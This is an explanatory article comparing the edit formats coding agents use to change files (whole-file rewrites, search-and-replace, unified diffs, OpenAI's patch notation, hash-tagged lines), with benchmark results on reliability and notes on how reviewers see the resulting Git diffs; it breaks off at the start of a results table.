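# How edit formats affect the reliability and human review of coding agents

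## How does a change get from the model to the reviewer?

A coding agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it read a project's files, run commands and change code. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The model produces only text, so the software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, applies its edits to the files and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

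To change a file, the model must write the change in a form the harness can apply, called the edit format. Some harnesses take a complete new copy of the file. Others take a short quotation of the old code with its replacement, or a diff, which marks added and removed lines with plus and minus signs. The formats differ in how much the model must write and how exactly it must reproduce code it has read, so the choice of format might well affect how often edits fail and how often they damage something. It might also affect reviewers, but less directly, because they do not normally read the edit as the model wrote it.

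### From text to a changed file

Take a small Python file, `users.py`, which extends an example that Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, use to compare formats:

```python
def process_all(users):
    for user in users:
        if not check_active(user):
            print("Warning.")
            process_user(user)
            continue

        if user.age >= 16:
            process_user(user)
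```

Suppose the agent has to change the call on line 5, which handles inactive users, to `process_user(user, False)` and leave the call on line 9 unchanged.

The agent starts by reading the file. In the tool described in Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the model issues a "view" command and the harness returns the contents with line numbers. The model then writes an edit that names the file, the old text and the new text. The harness counts how many times the old text occurs in the file. If it occurs once, the harness makes the replacement and reports success to the model. If it occurs nowhere or in several places, the harness leaves the file unchanged and returns an error message, and the model can try again. An edit that fails this way is called a rejected edit.

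In `users.py`, an edit that quotes only `process_user(user)` would fail, because that text occurs on two lines with the same indentation and the harness can't determine which one to change. The model has to quote a neighbouring line as well. An edit's anchor is whatever the harness uses to locate the edit, whether quoted text, a line number or a tag.

OpenAI's tool divides the work in the same way. The model proposes creating, updating or deleting a file, and the developer's application carries out the operation and reports "completed" or "failed". OpenAI's *Apply Patch* documentation advises developers to send an informative message with each failure so that the model can re-read the file or try a simpler change.

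The agent may repeat this loop many times, running tests in between. When it stops, a version-control program, nearly always Git, compares the edited files with the originals and prints the differences, called a diff. A person then reads the diff, often as part of a pull request, which is a proposal to add a set of changes to the main code.

### One change, five ways to write it

In a whole-file rewrite the model outputs the complete new text of the file:

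```python
def process_all(users):
    for user in users:
        if not check_active(user):
            print("Warning.")
            process_user(user, False)
            continue

        if user.age >= 16:
            process_user(user)
```

When the model writes out the full file, the harness overwrites the old one and doesn't have to locate the edit. The model must also reproduce every unchanged line, which hardly matters in a nine-line file but is a major drawback in a thousand-line one. *AiXapply* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-v3.2 took about 3,684 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 109 seconds to produce a full file, compared with 462 tokens and 14 seconds for a unified diff.

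A search-and-replace edit contains only the old text and what should take its place:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
            print("Warning.")
            process_user(user)
=======
            print("Warning.")
            process_user(user, False)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

*ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of software maintenance, instructs the model to write a search block that matches the file exactly, including whitespace and indentation, and in only one place. If the search block is empty, the replacement becomes the entire new file, so the same format can also be used to rewrite a whole file. Anthropic's tool makes the same edit but puts the search and replacement texts in separate fields, `old_str` and `new_str`, instead of using markers.

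A unified diff is the standard notation of version control:

```diff
--- users.py
+++ users.py
@@ -4,3 +4,3 @@
             print("Warning.")
-            process_user(user)
+            process_user(user, False)
             continue
```

A minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign marks an added one, and lines with neither are unchanged context. The standard form has three lines of context on each side of the change, but this shortened one has a single line. One continuous block like this is called a hunk. The header between the @ signs gives the hunk's position, which here starts at line 4 and covers three lines in both the old and new versions of the file. A program that has both versions can easily compute these numbers, but a model writing from left to right has to choose them before it has written the hunk they describe. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) points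 out this difficulty.

OpenAI's V4A patch looks like a unified diff but has no line numbers:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: users.py
@@ def process_all(users):
             print("Warning.")
-            process_user(user)
+            process_user(user, False)
             continue
*** End Patch
```

The optional text after the @ signs names a line, usually the start of a function or class, below which the harness should look. This is the full envelope that OpenClaw's *apply_patch tool* documents for another harness. One such patch can add, change, rename and delete several files. In OpenAI's own programming interface, each operation covers a single file, with the path in a separate field.

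The fifth way is to describe the change in words and let a second model write the edit:

> In users.py, where process_all handles an inactive user, pass False as the second argument to process_user. Do not change the other call.

This arrangement is a planner-and-editor split. In *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), the specially trained editor model receives a file path and an instruction of this sort, and then chooses between a search-and-replace edit and a whole-file rewrite. The editor in *ChainSWE* has to answer in search-and-replace blocks. The split therefore still needs an edit format, but a different model writes the edit, with less material in its context.

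Real systems use variations on all of these. The model behind GitHub Copilot's suggestions writes patches anchored to specific lines, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a "line diff" that lists only the added and deleted lines with their numbers. The developers tried it before settling on search-and-replace. An agent with command-line access needs no edit format in the harness, because it can run `sed -i '5s/(user)/(user, False)/' users.py` to change line 5 directly.

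### The formal definition

Cheng and colleagues give a definition that covers the formats in which a model writes the change itself. Let C be the code before the change and C′ the code after it. An edit format is a pair of functions. Diff takes the two versions and returns a representation of the change. Patch takes the old version and a representation, and returns code. For every C and C′ the pair must satisfy

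Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

In words, recording a change in the format and then applying that record to the old code produces exactly the new code. The whole-file rewrite is the special case Diff(C, C′) = C′, where the record is the new file and Patch does not use the old one.

The identity guarantees that a format can express any change without loss, but not that a model will write the change correctly. An agent never runs Diff, because it has no finished C′ to compare with C. It writes a representation E directly, from its idea of what the code should become. Patch(C, E) may then be the intended C′, or the harness may reject E because it finds no unique place to apply it. The third possibility is a silent error, in which the harness applies E without reporting an error but produces code that nobody intended, with lines lost, misplaced or wrongly altered. A plain whole-file rewrite has no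 anchor to match, so the harness cannot reject it for a failed match, and any copying mistake goes straight into the file.

There is also more than one correct E. The hunk above would be equally valid with one or three lines of context on each side. Comparing a model's diff with a reference diff would have penalised harmless differences, so Glukhov and colleagues based their main scores on applying the model's diff to the old code and comparing the result with the new code.

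### What the reviewer's diff depends on

The same reasoning applies to the person at the end of the route. Write G for the comparison that Git makes. The reviewer sees

G(C, Patch(C, E))

and E appears there only inside Patch(C, E). If two agents arrive at the same nine lines, one by rewriting the file and the other by replacing two quoted lines, Git receives the same pair of files and prints the same diff. A whole-file rewrite does not show up as nine removed and nine added lines. It shows up as one of each, in a unified diff like the one above, plus a few header lines that Git adds. The number of context lines and the layout depend on the settings of the reviewer's tools, which are the same whatever the agent did.

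The model's edit and the reviewer's diff are easy to confuse because both can be unified diffs. A diff written by a model may contain wrong line numbers or quote code that does not exist. Git computes the reviewer's diff from the actual files before and after the edit, so it shows accurately what changed, even where the change is a mistake.

The edit format can still affect what the reviewer sees, because it affects which lines the model might change by mistake. Suppose the model, while copying all of `users.py`, also changed "Warning." to "Warning!". Git would include that line in the diff, and the reviewer would have to decide whether the change was intentional. With the search-and-replace edit above, the model could have made the same mistake in the line it quoted as an anchor, but not in lines it didn't copy.

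Edit formats can also affect the result through errors along the way, which are harder for the reviewer to see. A rejected edit changes no file, so it doesn't appear in the diff. But it uses a turn, adds an error message to the model's context, and can change how the agent proceeds. For example, Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code of Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, that it switches to writing the whole file after three failed edits. The reviewer's diff compares only the first and last states of the files, so it also leaves out anything the agent did and then undid.

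Benchmark scores, like the diff, depend on the final code and don't show how the agent reached it. SWE-bench Verified, the most common test for coding agents, consists of 500 real problem reports from projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent must change the project's code to fix each problem, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks in which the final code passes the task's tests. Zhang and colleagues complain that this rate hides the work a model may have wasted on a badly formatted edit before the agent recovered.

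The last route requires a person to watch the run. Some harnesses ask for approval before they apply an edit, and OpenAI's development kit has a setting for this, `needsApproval`. The harness determines what the approver sees. Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, takes exact text replacements from the model but shows a diff preview before it executes them, so even a person watching the run may not read the format the model wrote. The format does affect how much each approval request covers, because a patch can bundle changes to several files, while a search-and-replace edit may change a single spot. A person who approves shell commands may have to judge a line of `sed` with no diff at all. The format also affects Copilot's users, because the model returns several patches in one answer and the editor stores them. It can then show the next patch as soon as the developer accepts the first.

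### Which formats agents use

Two studies of 2026 answer this from source code. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined 13 open-source agents. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven systems as they stood in July 2026, including Claude Code, which Rombaut left out because Anthropic had not published its source; Barbaste and colleagues worked from a snapshot in circulation. They count eight fundamentally different editing strategies. Their findings for the ten systems that they class as code editors come to this:

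| Agent | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Exact search-and-replace |
| Codex CLI | Patch in OpenAI's notation |
| Gemini CLI | Search-and-replace, or a whole file |
| Mistral Vibe | Exact search-and-replace; whole files only when new |
| OpenHands | Search-and-replace in two dialects, or a patch |
| Aider | One of 13 formats, depending on the model |
| Hermes | Search-and-replace or a V4A patch; whole file as a fallback |
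| Pi | Several exact replacements in one call |
| OpenCode | Patch for GPT models, search-and-replace for others |
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands |

The survey calls the eleventh, OpenClaw, "not a code editor", but according to OpenClaw's documentation, the patch tool quoted earlier is on by default.

Eight of the ten harnesses offer some form of search-and-replace, and five accept a patch in OpenAI's style. Almost none still require models to write the ordinary unified diff, the notation that reviewers read, though Aider includes it among its 13 formats.

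Rombaut finds exact string replacement in five of 13 agents, but the count would be ten if it included the search-and-replace tools of Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenCode, Aider's search-and-replace blocks, and AutoCodeRover's paired tags for original and patched code. The five include Codex CLI, whose V4A format Barbaste and colleagues class as a patch language. Both classifications are defensible. A V4A patch looks like a diff, but it has no line numbers, so the harness has to find the old lines by their text, much as it does for a search-and-replace edit.

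Rombaut attributes developers' convergence on search-and-replace to independent teams discovering that exact matching is more reliable than line numbers or unified diffs. That would be decent evidence for the format if the teams were independent, but Barbaste and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they were. Comments in OpenCode's matching code credit Cline and Gemini CLI, and comments in Hermes credit OpenCode. These comments show that developers read each other's code, but they concern how a harness finds the quoted text and don't show that anyone copied the decision to use search-and-replace.

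How model companies train their models probably matters too. Anthropic says the schema of its editing tool is built into the model, and OpenAI says developers don't need to supply one because the model can already construct the operations. When Glukhov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a diff without specifying the notation, it frequently answered in V4A, the format OpenAI had trained it on. Developers who want their harness to support OpenAI's models therefore have a good reason to accept V4A, whatever its merits. OpenCode, which chooses the format according to the model, accepts V4A for GPT models.

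Edit formats are also still changing. Between April and July 2026, Mistral Vibe dropped its tool for search-and-replace blocks and adopted Claude Code's strict single-match rule. Barbaste and colleagues read this as a sign that stronger models need less tolerance from the harness. The evidence is thin because, by their own correction, the old tool had never applied an approximate match and had used approximate matching only to write more helpful error messages. Meanwhile, Gemini CLI had become more tolerant by adding a call to a language model that repairs failed edits.

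Barbaste and colleagues call the editing strategy one of the factors that most affect how accurately an agent modifies code. Their survey cannot support that claim, because they examined source code and ran no benchmarks. Rombaut did not measure performance either, explaining that published scores come from agents running on different models and that the model probably matters more than the harness. Measuring the format's effect requires experiments that hold the model fixed and change only the edit format.

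## Which edit formats do models write correctly?

In most direct comparisons, models write search-and-replace edits correctly more often than unified diffs. Whole-file rewrites do about as well as the best edits when the code is short, but they cost far more on long files. These findings come from two kinds of experiment, and a format can do well in one kind and badly in the other. Some experiments measure how well a model writes a format, with or without training on it. Others test whether a perfectly written edit is applied in the right place, without involving a model.

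### Writing down a known change

Diff-XYZ, a benchmark that Glukhov and colleagues published in October 2025, doesn't require models to decide what to change. It contains 1,000 edits from public commits, 200 each in Python, JavaScript, Java, Kotlin and Rust. Each edit changes a single file, and half of the edits have several hunks.

Each edit in the benchmark consists of old code, new code and a diff. In each of the three tasks, the model receives two of these and writes the third. It writes the new code in "apply", the old code in "anti-apply" and the diff in "diff generation". Diff generation is the closest to an agent's work, although an agent has no finished new version to look at.

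The main score for the first two tasks is exact match, ignoring blank lines. For diff generation, the patched code has to match, so a diff that doesn't apply scores zero. A separate score measures whether the model listed the right added and removed lines, even if the diff as a whole failed. These are the exact-match scores for diff generation:

| Model | Unified diff | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|
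| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.23 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o identified the changed lines about equally well in both formats. It scored 0.90 for added lines with unified diffs and 0.91 with search-and-replace, and 0.84 and 0.83 for removed lines. Most of the gap between the two formats must therefore come from the material around the changed lines, such as context lines and hunk structure.

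Wrong line numbers explain little of the gap in this experiment, because Glukhov and colleagues used the numbers in hunk headers only when a hunk could fit in several places, which was true of less than 1% of the dataset. When they removed the numbers from the unified diff's headers, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.81 to 0.69. They suggest that the numbers help a model keep its hunks in file order, and that models have seen few diffs without them. Scores were much lower when they replaced the plus and minus signs with the words ADD and DEL, at 0.08 for GPT-4.1.

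GPT-4.1-nano is the exception in the table. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking distinctive anchors, but size can't be the whole explanation, since the tiny Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 0.20 with search-and-replace and zero with unified diffs. An inability to read the format doesn't explain the exception either, since GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.54 on the apply task with search-and-replace edits and 0.37 with unified diffs.

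The benchmark tested only models that answer without a reasoning stage, with one attempt each, and newer models have since superseded all of them. I would therefore not treat the scores as failure rates for a current agent. They are better evidence of which format is harder to write.

### Training a model on each format

A model that writes poor unified diffs may simply need practice. In April 2026 Cheng and colleagues tested this by training separate copies of the same model on the same edits, with each copy learning a different format. They then measured how often the edited code passed its tests on four Python benchmarks, made up mostly of short functions. The averages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were:

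| Format | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole file, no extra training | 48.70 |
| Whole file | 57.07 |
| Unified diff without context lines | 14.07 |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the source | 31.13 |
| Unified diff with three context lines | 33.15 |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the source | 37.66 |
| Content-anchored diff, shortest unique anchor | 45.68 |
| Content-anchored diff, at least three context lines | 54.43 |

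In a content-anchored diff, the patch program finds each hunk by quoted text instead of line numbers, and that text must occur only once in the file. Switching from line numbers to quoted text accounts for most of the improvement in the table, and quoting longer passages adds almost nine points more.

Cheng and colleagues tested the unified diff much more harshly than Diff-XYZ did. Their patch program placed changes by line number alone, without checking the surrounding text, so a wrong number put the change in the wrong place instead of causing a rejection. Nearly all the diffs with line numbers applied, but an automatic code checker then found extensive damage. Copies of the model trained on these formats did worse than the original model did when it rewrote whole files.

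Layout matters as well as anchoring. With at least three context lines in every format, the model scored 45.13 when it mixed unchanged, added and removed lines, as a unified diff does. It scored 54.43 when it wrote the whole old block followed by the whole new one, and 55.90 when it used search-and-replace markers, a different notation for the same layout. Cheng and colleagues still rejected the markers for their main experiments because an edit breaks if the code contains the marker text.

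Whole-file output had a much larger lead in an experiment with smaller models. In *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, Andrejev (2026) trained two models either to write the complete file or to make a series of search-and-replace edits. The tasks were in Dart, the language of Google's Flutter app toolkit. With a half-billion-parameter model, 90.0% of the whole-file results passed Dart's static analysis (automatic checks that don't run the program), compared with 50.1% of the edit-based results. The editing version did worse despite training on about ten times as much text.

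These tasks may have favoured whole files, though. Runs averaged about nine edits, which is closer to building a program piece by piece than to fixing a line, and the model received no error messages between edits. The editing version was competitive only when a task needed a few local changes.

Current models don't necessarily need special training to rewrite a file. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) tested two of them on changing single values in configuration files for Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers. Claude Sonnet 5 produced a correct file in 97.6% of 415 runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 2.4%, because it usually also changed other parts of the file.

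The edit format did affect the reviewer's diff here. Gemini's rewrites averaged a 921-line diff for a change to one value, compared with about two lines for Sonnet 5. About 80 of the 83 tasks involved the same long file, so the percentages may reflect that file as much as the models.

### Why line numbers go wrong

Davineni also asked Sonnet 5 for unified diffs of the same changes, then gave the 415 answers to several patch programs. The results go a long way towards explaining why studies disagree about unified diffs:

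| How the program places the diff | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly, as written | 2.7% | 0% |
| By unique content, ignoring line numbers | 67.5% | 0% |
| GNU patch, set to tolerate mismatches | 82.4% | 14.0% |

Most of the diffs that the strict program rejected had correct content but wrong line numbers. GNU patch, a standard tool, applied many of these diffs correctly but put others in the wrong place without reporting an error. Sending the strict program's error back to the model didn't help much. In the main run, up to two retries raised Sonnet 5's success rate from 1.2% to 10.8%.

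Models also get the line counts in hunk headers wrong. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a correct one-line fix that would fail because the header gives a count of four instead of three. Ark, the research agent in that study, recounts the lines and rewrites the header before applying the patch. This repair is easy because the hunk contains the lines to count. A wrong starting position is harder to fix because the program has to search the file for the right place.

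Printed line numbers reduce the problem but don't solve it. In a test from *CTE-Bench* (2026), models saw two versions of a source file with numbered lines and had to name the line that differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the exact line number 54.8% of the time and came within one line 91.2% of the time. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 were exact only about 7% of the time. The test had only 49 distinct changes, so Sonnet's exact score has a margin of error of about 13 points.

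When an edit identifies code by line number, being off by one line usually ruins it. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, proposes a format in which the model writes only the new text and refers to unchanged passages by their line ranges. When Liu took correct edits in this format and randomly shifted the ends of each range by at most one line, only 15.5% still gave exactly the right result. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) instead moves the code after the agent has read it. A shift of one line made edits by line range silently corrupt 99.1% of files. An agent can easily cause such a shift itself by inserting a line near the top of a file and then using the old line numbers for an edit further down.

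GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions use line numbers and quoted text together. Each patch in the format, which Microsoft described in November 2026, gives a file and line number and must then delete at least one existing line. To insert a line after the warning in `users.py`, the model has to delete the warning and write it again:

```
/project/users.py:4
-            print("Warning.")
+            print("Warning.")
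+            log_inactive(user)
```

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that this compulsory deletion reduced off-by-one errors in line numbers in preliminary experiments, but gives no figure. One likely reason is that a line number alone doesn't show whether to insert before or after that line, while a deletion refers to one particular line. The quoted line also serves as a check, because if the model had written 5 instead of 4, the text would not match and the patch would be invalid.

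The check can't catch every mistake. If `process_user(user)` appears on lines 5 and 9, an edit meant for line 5 still passes when the model writes 9. Microsoft's developers also found that the model sometimes placed a series of correct insertions one or a few lines from where they belonged, and they added training data to address this. Asking for more edits per answer made invalid patches more common. Among 11 versions of the model, which averaged 1.32 to 2.33 patches per answer, the rate of invalid patches ranged from 2.36% to 12.23%.

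Some harnesses avoid counting altogether by labelling each line with a short hash that the model can cite.

### When the quoted text occurs twice

Search-and-replace edits can change the wrong passage when the quoted text occurs more than once. In one experiment, Liu took 97 correct edits to prose, Python and JavaScript, converted each automatically into several formats, and applied them. The unified diffs reproduced all 97 results, but the search-and-replace edits failed in 11 cases, each time because the program replaced the first occurrence of repeated text. This seems at first to contradict the results in favour of search-and-replace.

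No model wrote these edits. A program calculated the line numbers in the unified diffs, so they were correct, and the context lines were exact copies. The experiment tests whether a notation identifies the right place when the edit is written perfectly. Glukhov and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues measured how often a model writes an edit correctly, so their results and Liu's can all be true.

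Liu's line-range format reproduced all 482 edits in one test when a program wrote the ranges. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on at most a few hundred examples, got only 12% to 17% of new Python fixes exactly right. It got both the starting and ending lines wrong in about two-thirds to three-quarters of its attempts.

The 11 search-and-replace failures also depend on the harness. Anthropic's tool would have rejected those edits, and a model could then have quoted a few more lines to make the anchor unique. Andrejev's harness, like Liu's, applied the edit at the first match. Among runs that finished normally, the half-billion-parameter model passed static analysis 80.0% of the time when every anchor was unique and 17.5% when at least one was ambiguous.

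Some of that difference may reflect harder tasks, since a long run has more chances to produce an ambiguous anchor. Unique anchors would not have closed the gap with whole-file output. The whole-file model passed 92.4% of the tasks where the editing model had no ambiguous anchors.

Names can be ambiguous too. *Look Before You Leap* includes a format that replaces a whole function identified by name. Even though the code had not shifted, 12.7% of those edits changed the wrong function because another had the same name.

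### Writing complete blocks of code

Cheng and colleagues found that their content-anchored diffs did slightly worse than whole-file rewrites, even with long anchors. They attribute this to fragmentation, since a hunk can begin in the middle of a loop and end halfway through a condition, while models learn mostly from complete code. Their two new formats, BlockDiff and FuncDiff, have the model rewrite complete pieces of code.

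To create training examples, a program first parses the old file into nested blocks such as loops, branches and functions. Lines outside any of these, such as imports, form their own blocks. The program then computes an ordinary diff and enlarges each hunk to the smallest block, or run of neighbouring blocks, that contains it. If the enlarged hunk's text also occurs elsewhere in the file, the program adds neighbouring blocks and then the enclosing one until the text is unique. Finally, it merges hunks that overlap or belong to the same block.

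BlockDiff can use any of these blocks, but FuncDiff uses only whole functions, not loops or branches. For the change in `users.py`, BlockDiff would replace the four-line branch that handles inactive users, while FuncDiff would replace all of `process_all`, which is the whole file. The harness doesn't need a parser to apply the edit, because it only has to find the old text and substitute the new.

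| Model | Content-anchored diff | BlockDiff | FuncDiff | Whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 48.92 | 50.64 | 50.79 | 52.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.43 | 55.98 | 57.32 | 57.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 62.16 | 64.11 | 64.89 | 63.89 |

These are again average percentages of tests passed. FuncDiff slightly beat whole-file rewriting with both Qwen models and did slightly worse with DeepSeek-Coder. Its consistent improvement over content-anchored diffs fits the theory about fragments, but some of the gain may come from larger blocks being more likely to match only one place in the file. Cheng and colleagues found that their content-anchored diffs often failed to apply because the model had quoted too little.

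FuncDiff's special blocks let models edit imports and other lines outside functions, which simpler function-level formats don't allow. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trained models to write tests for reported bugs, chose search-and-replace over formats that can only insert or replace functions, because those formats don't allow edits to imports, global constants or class attributes.

### Formats familiar from training

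Models tend to fall back on notations they have seen before. In Diff-XYZ, GPT-4.1 answered in V4A for more than half of its diffs when the prompt didn't describe the unified format, and its exact-match score was 0.34. Adding a description raised the score to 0.76. When Cheng and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a description and one example of BlockDiff, about 58% of its answers produced no valid change, often because it had written an ordinary unified diff.

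An unfamiliar restriction can have the same effect as an unfamiliar notation. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a line-range format for editing documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The format lets a model replace lines but not delete them. The model tried to delete unwanted lines by replacing them with nothing, which the parser does not accept. The parser rejected a quarter of the model's 192 edits, and all the rejected edits were for two of the eight kinds of fault in the test.

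A comparison that relies on prompting therefore measures the model's familiarity with each format as well as the format's inherent difficulty. Training a separate copy of a model on each format, as Cheng and colleagues did, reduces this problem but can't remove it, because the base models had already been trained on large amounts of code and, presumably, many ordinary diffs.

### When a diff costs more than the whole file

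Formats that copy less code should be cheaper, but the saving depends on the length of the file and how scattered the changes are. Suppose a file has n lines of c tokens each, and the agent has to change k separate lines. Each edit includes u unchanged lines on either side and h tokens of headers or markers. Leaving aside the file name, the output costs are:

- Whole file: cn
- Unified diff: k[(2u + 2)c + h]
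- Search-and-replace: k[(4u + 2)c + h]

Search-and-replace uses more tokens per context line than a unified diff because the model writes each one twice, once in the old text and once in the new. If each line takes 10 tokens and each edit has 15 tokens of overhead and three context lines on each side, a one-line change takes 95 tokens as a unified diff and 155 as a search-and-replace edit. Rewriting a 100-line file takes 1,000 tokens, so either format uses far fewer for a single change. But a unified diff uses more tokens than the rewrite at 11 separate changes, and search-and-replace does at seven. Rewriting the nine-line `users.py` takes about 90 tokens, which is fewer than a single change takes in either format.

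A search-and-replace edit with one context line instead of three would use 75 tokens, and it would take 14 such edits to exceed the rewrite's token count. Long anchors are more likely to be unique, but they use more tokens, which reduces the format's advantage over a rewrite.

Liu measured the same pattern. For short Python fixes, a unified diff averaged 54.9 tokens, the complete new code 53.8, and search-and-replace 38.0. For longer prose documents, the unified diff took 67.1 tokens and the complete text 694.6. In Davineni's configuration files, a diff took roughly 200 tokens and a rewrite roughly 9,300. In an early run, an output limit of 4,000 tokens cut off Sonnet 5's rewrites, so its measured success rate was 2.4% instead of 97.6%.

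AdaEdit, another method from Cheng and colleagues, trains a model to choose the shorter format for each edit. For every training example, a program writes the change both as a diff and as complete code, then keeps the version with fewer tokens as the answer to learn. In their main training set, the diff was shorter in only 19% to 24% of cases, depending on the type of diff.

On 80 benchmark tasks with more than 300 tokens of input code, whole-file output averaged 648 tokens and passed 39.75% of the time. FuncDiff with AdaEdit averaged 482 tokens, 26% fewer, and passed 40.69% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report a token reduction of over 30% on long code, but on these tasks only the content-anchored diff with AdaEdit reduced tokens that much, and it passed only 33.00% of the time.

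Larger models did not choose the shorter edit format reliably from prompting alone. After seeing one example, GPT-5 chose the shorter of BlockDiff and complete code 56.5% of the time. The trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B chose the shorter format 91.0% of the time.

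## How much does the edit format change an agent's success rate?

In published tests, switching edit formats has changed success rates by up to about sixty percentage points, though in some tests there was no detectable change. The largest gains were in models that could hardly write their original format. Strong models finish about the same number of tasks in several formats, partly because an agent can try again after a rejected edit.

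If each attempt at an edit failed independently with probability f, all r attempts would fail with probability f^r, so with a format that fails half the time, only about 6% of edits would still fail after four attempts. In practice, a model that gets a format wrong tends to repeat the mistake, which is why retries helped Sonnet 5 so little in Davineni's test. Failure rates for single edits therefore can't predict how many tasks an agent will finish, and the effect on whole tasks has to be measured directly.

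### Aider's comparison in 2023

Aider's developers ran an early test of this kind in 2023, using 133 Python exercises from the practice site Exercism. Each exercise came with instructions and a file of empty functions. The model filled in the functions, Aider saved the result, and the exercise counted as complete if its unit tests passed. If they failed, Aider showed the model up to 50 lines of test errors and let it try once more.

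Across the four formats, the model wrote either the whole file or search-and-replace blocks, which Aider calls "diff", and did so either as plain text or inside a function call. Function calls, then a new feature of OpenAI's interface, returned answers in JSON, a notation for structured data. Inside JSON, the model has to write every line break in the code as `\n` and put a backslash before every double quotation mark.

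Returning whole files in plain text worked best across the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, according to Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*. The older of two GPT-3.5 versions passed 46% of the exercises on the first try with whole files and 30% with search-and-replace. The newer one passed 39% and about 19%. With search-and-replace, GPT-3.5 often quoted the entire old file and then the entire new one, which costs twice as much as returning only the new file. GPT-4 did about equally well with both plain-text formats, so Aider used search-and-replace with it to save time and money.

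Every model did worse with function calls than with plain whole files. Aider's developers concluded that complex formats make a model write worse code as well as more malformed edits. The comparison gives this some support, since the model had to write the same whole file with or without JSON around it. But an exercise could fail because the code was wrong or because Aider couldn't save it, and the developers didn't publish separate counts. The exercises also favoured whole files, because most of each file was new code.

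OpenAI later ran both plain-text formats on Aider's "polyglot" benchmark, which has exercises in several languages and allows one retry. These are the percentages solved, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published in April 2025:

| Model | Whole file | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.7 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
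| o1 | 64.6 | 61.7 |
| o3-mini | 66.7 | 60.4 |

Switching from whole files to search-and-replace lowered GPT-4o's score by 12.5 points but did not lower the score of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had specifically trained on diff formats. As a result, GPT-4.1 solved 2.9 times as many exercises as GPT-4o with search-and-replace, but only 1.7 times as many with whole files. Some of the larger gap comes from GPT-4.1 being better at writing the search-and-replace format.

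### Lines with hash tags

The most striking recent result comes from Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains oh-my-pi, a variant of the Pi agent. In Bölük's format, the harness tags every line the model reads with its number and a short hash, a code computed from the line's text. With made-up hashes, part of `users.py` would look like this:

```
4:7c|            print("Warning.")
5:e1|            process_user(user)
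6:b8|            continue
```

To change the call, the model sends the harness a command to replace line `5:e1` with new text. It can also specify a range of lines or insert text after a tag. It never has to copy the old code, which is the main difficulty of search-and-replace.

The hash also guards against outdated line numbers. If the agent has since inserted a line near the top of the file, line 5 now holds the `print` call, whose hash is `7c`, so the harness rejects the edit. In *Look Before You Leap*, the same one-line shift silently corrupted nearly every file when edits used plain line ranges.

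Two hexadecimal characters allow only 256 hashes, so a changed line will occasionally keep its old tag by chance. If the hash covers only a line's text, the identical lines 5 and 9 of `users.py` also get the same tag, which is as ambiguous as Copilot's quoted lines.

*I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) compared this format with search-and-replace and with an OpenAI-style patch. For each task, a program took a random file from React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces, and introduced a small bug such as a swapped operator or a missing early return. The model received a plain-English description of the bug and had to repair it. An attempt succeeded if the repaired file matched the original after automatic formatting. Sixteen models each did 180 tasks three times with every format.

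The patch format performed worst for nearly every model, and hash tags matched or beat search-and-replace for most models. Grok Code Fast 1's success rate rose from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with hash tags. Patches failed 50.7% of the time for Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens with hash tags, which Bölük attributes to fewer retries.

However, patches were a weak baseline for these models. The notation is OpenAI's, and a developer who uses Grok would more likely choose a harness with search-and-replace. The gain over search-and-replace matters more in practice and was much smaller. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hash tags, five points above what seems to be its search-and-replace score. If all 540 attempts were independent, the margin of error for that difference would also be about five points, so the gain could be due to chance. Chance can't explain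 the sixty-point rise, though, and that rise is good evidence that an unsuitable format can hide most of a model's ability.

### A replication with no clear winner

A developer who writes as nwyin repeated the comparison between hash tags and search-and-replace before choosing a default for a new harness called tau. The replication used the same kind of task, with small bugs introduced into existing Python, TypeScript and Rust projects. nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, reports these success rates, with search-and-replace first and hash tags second:

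| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
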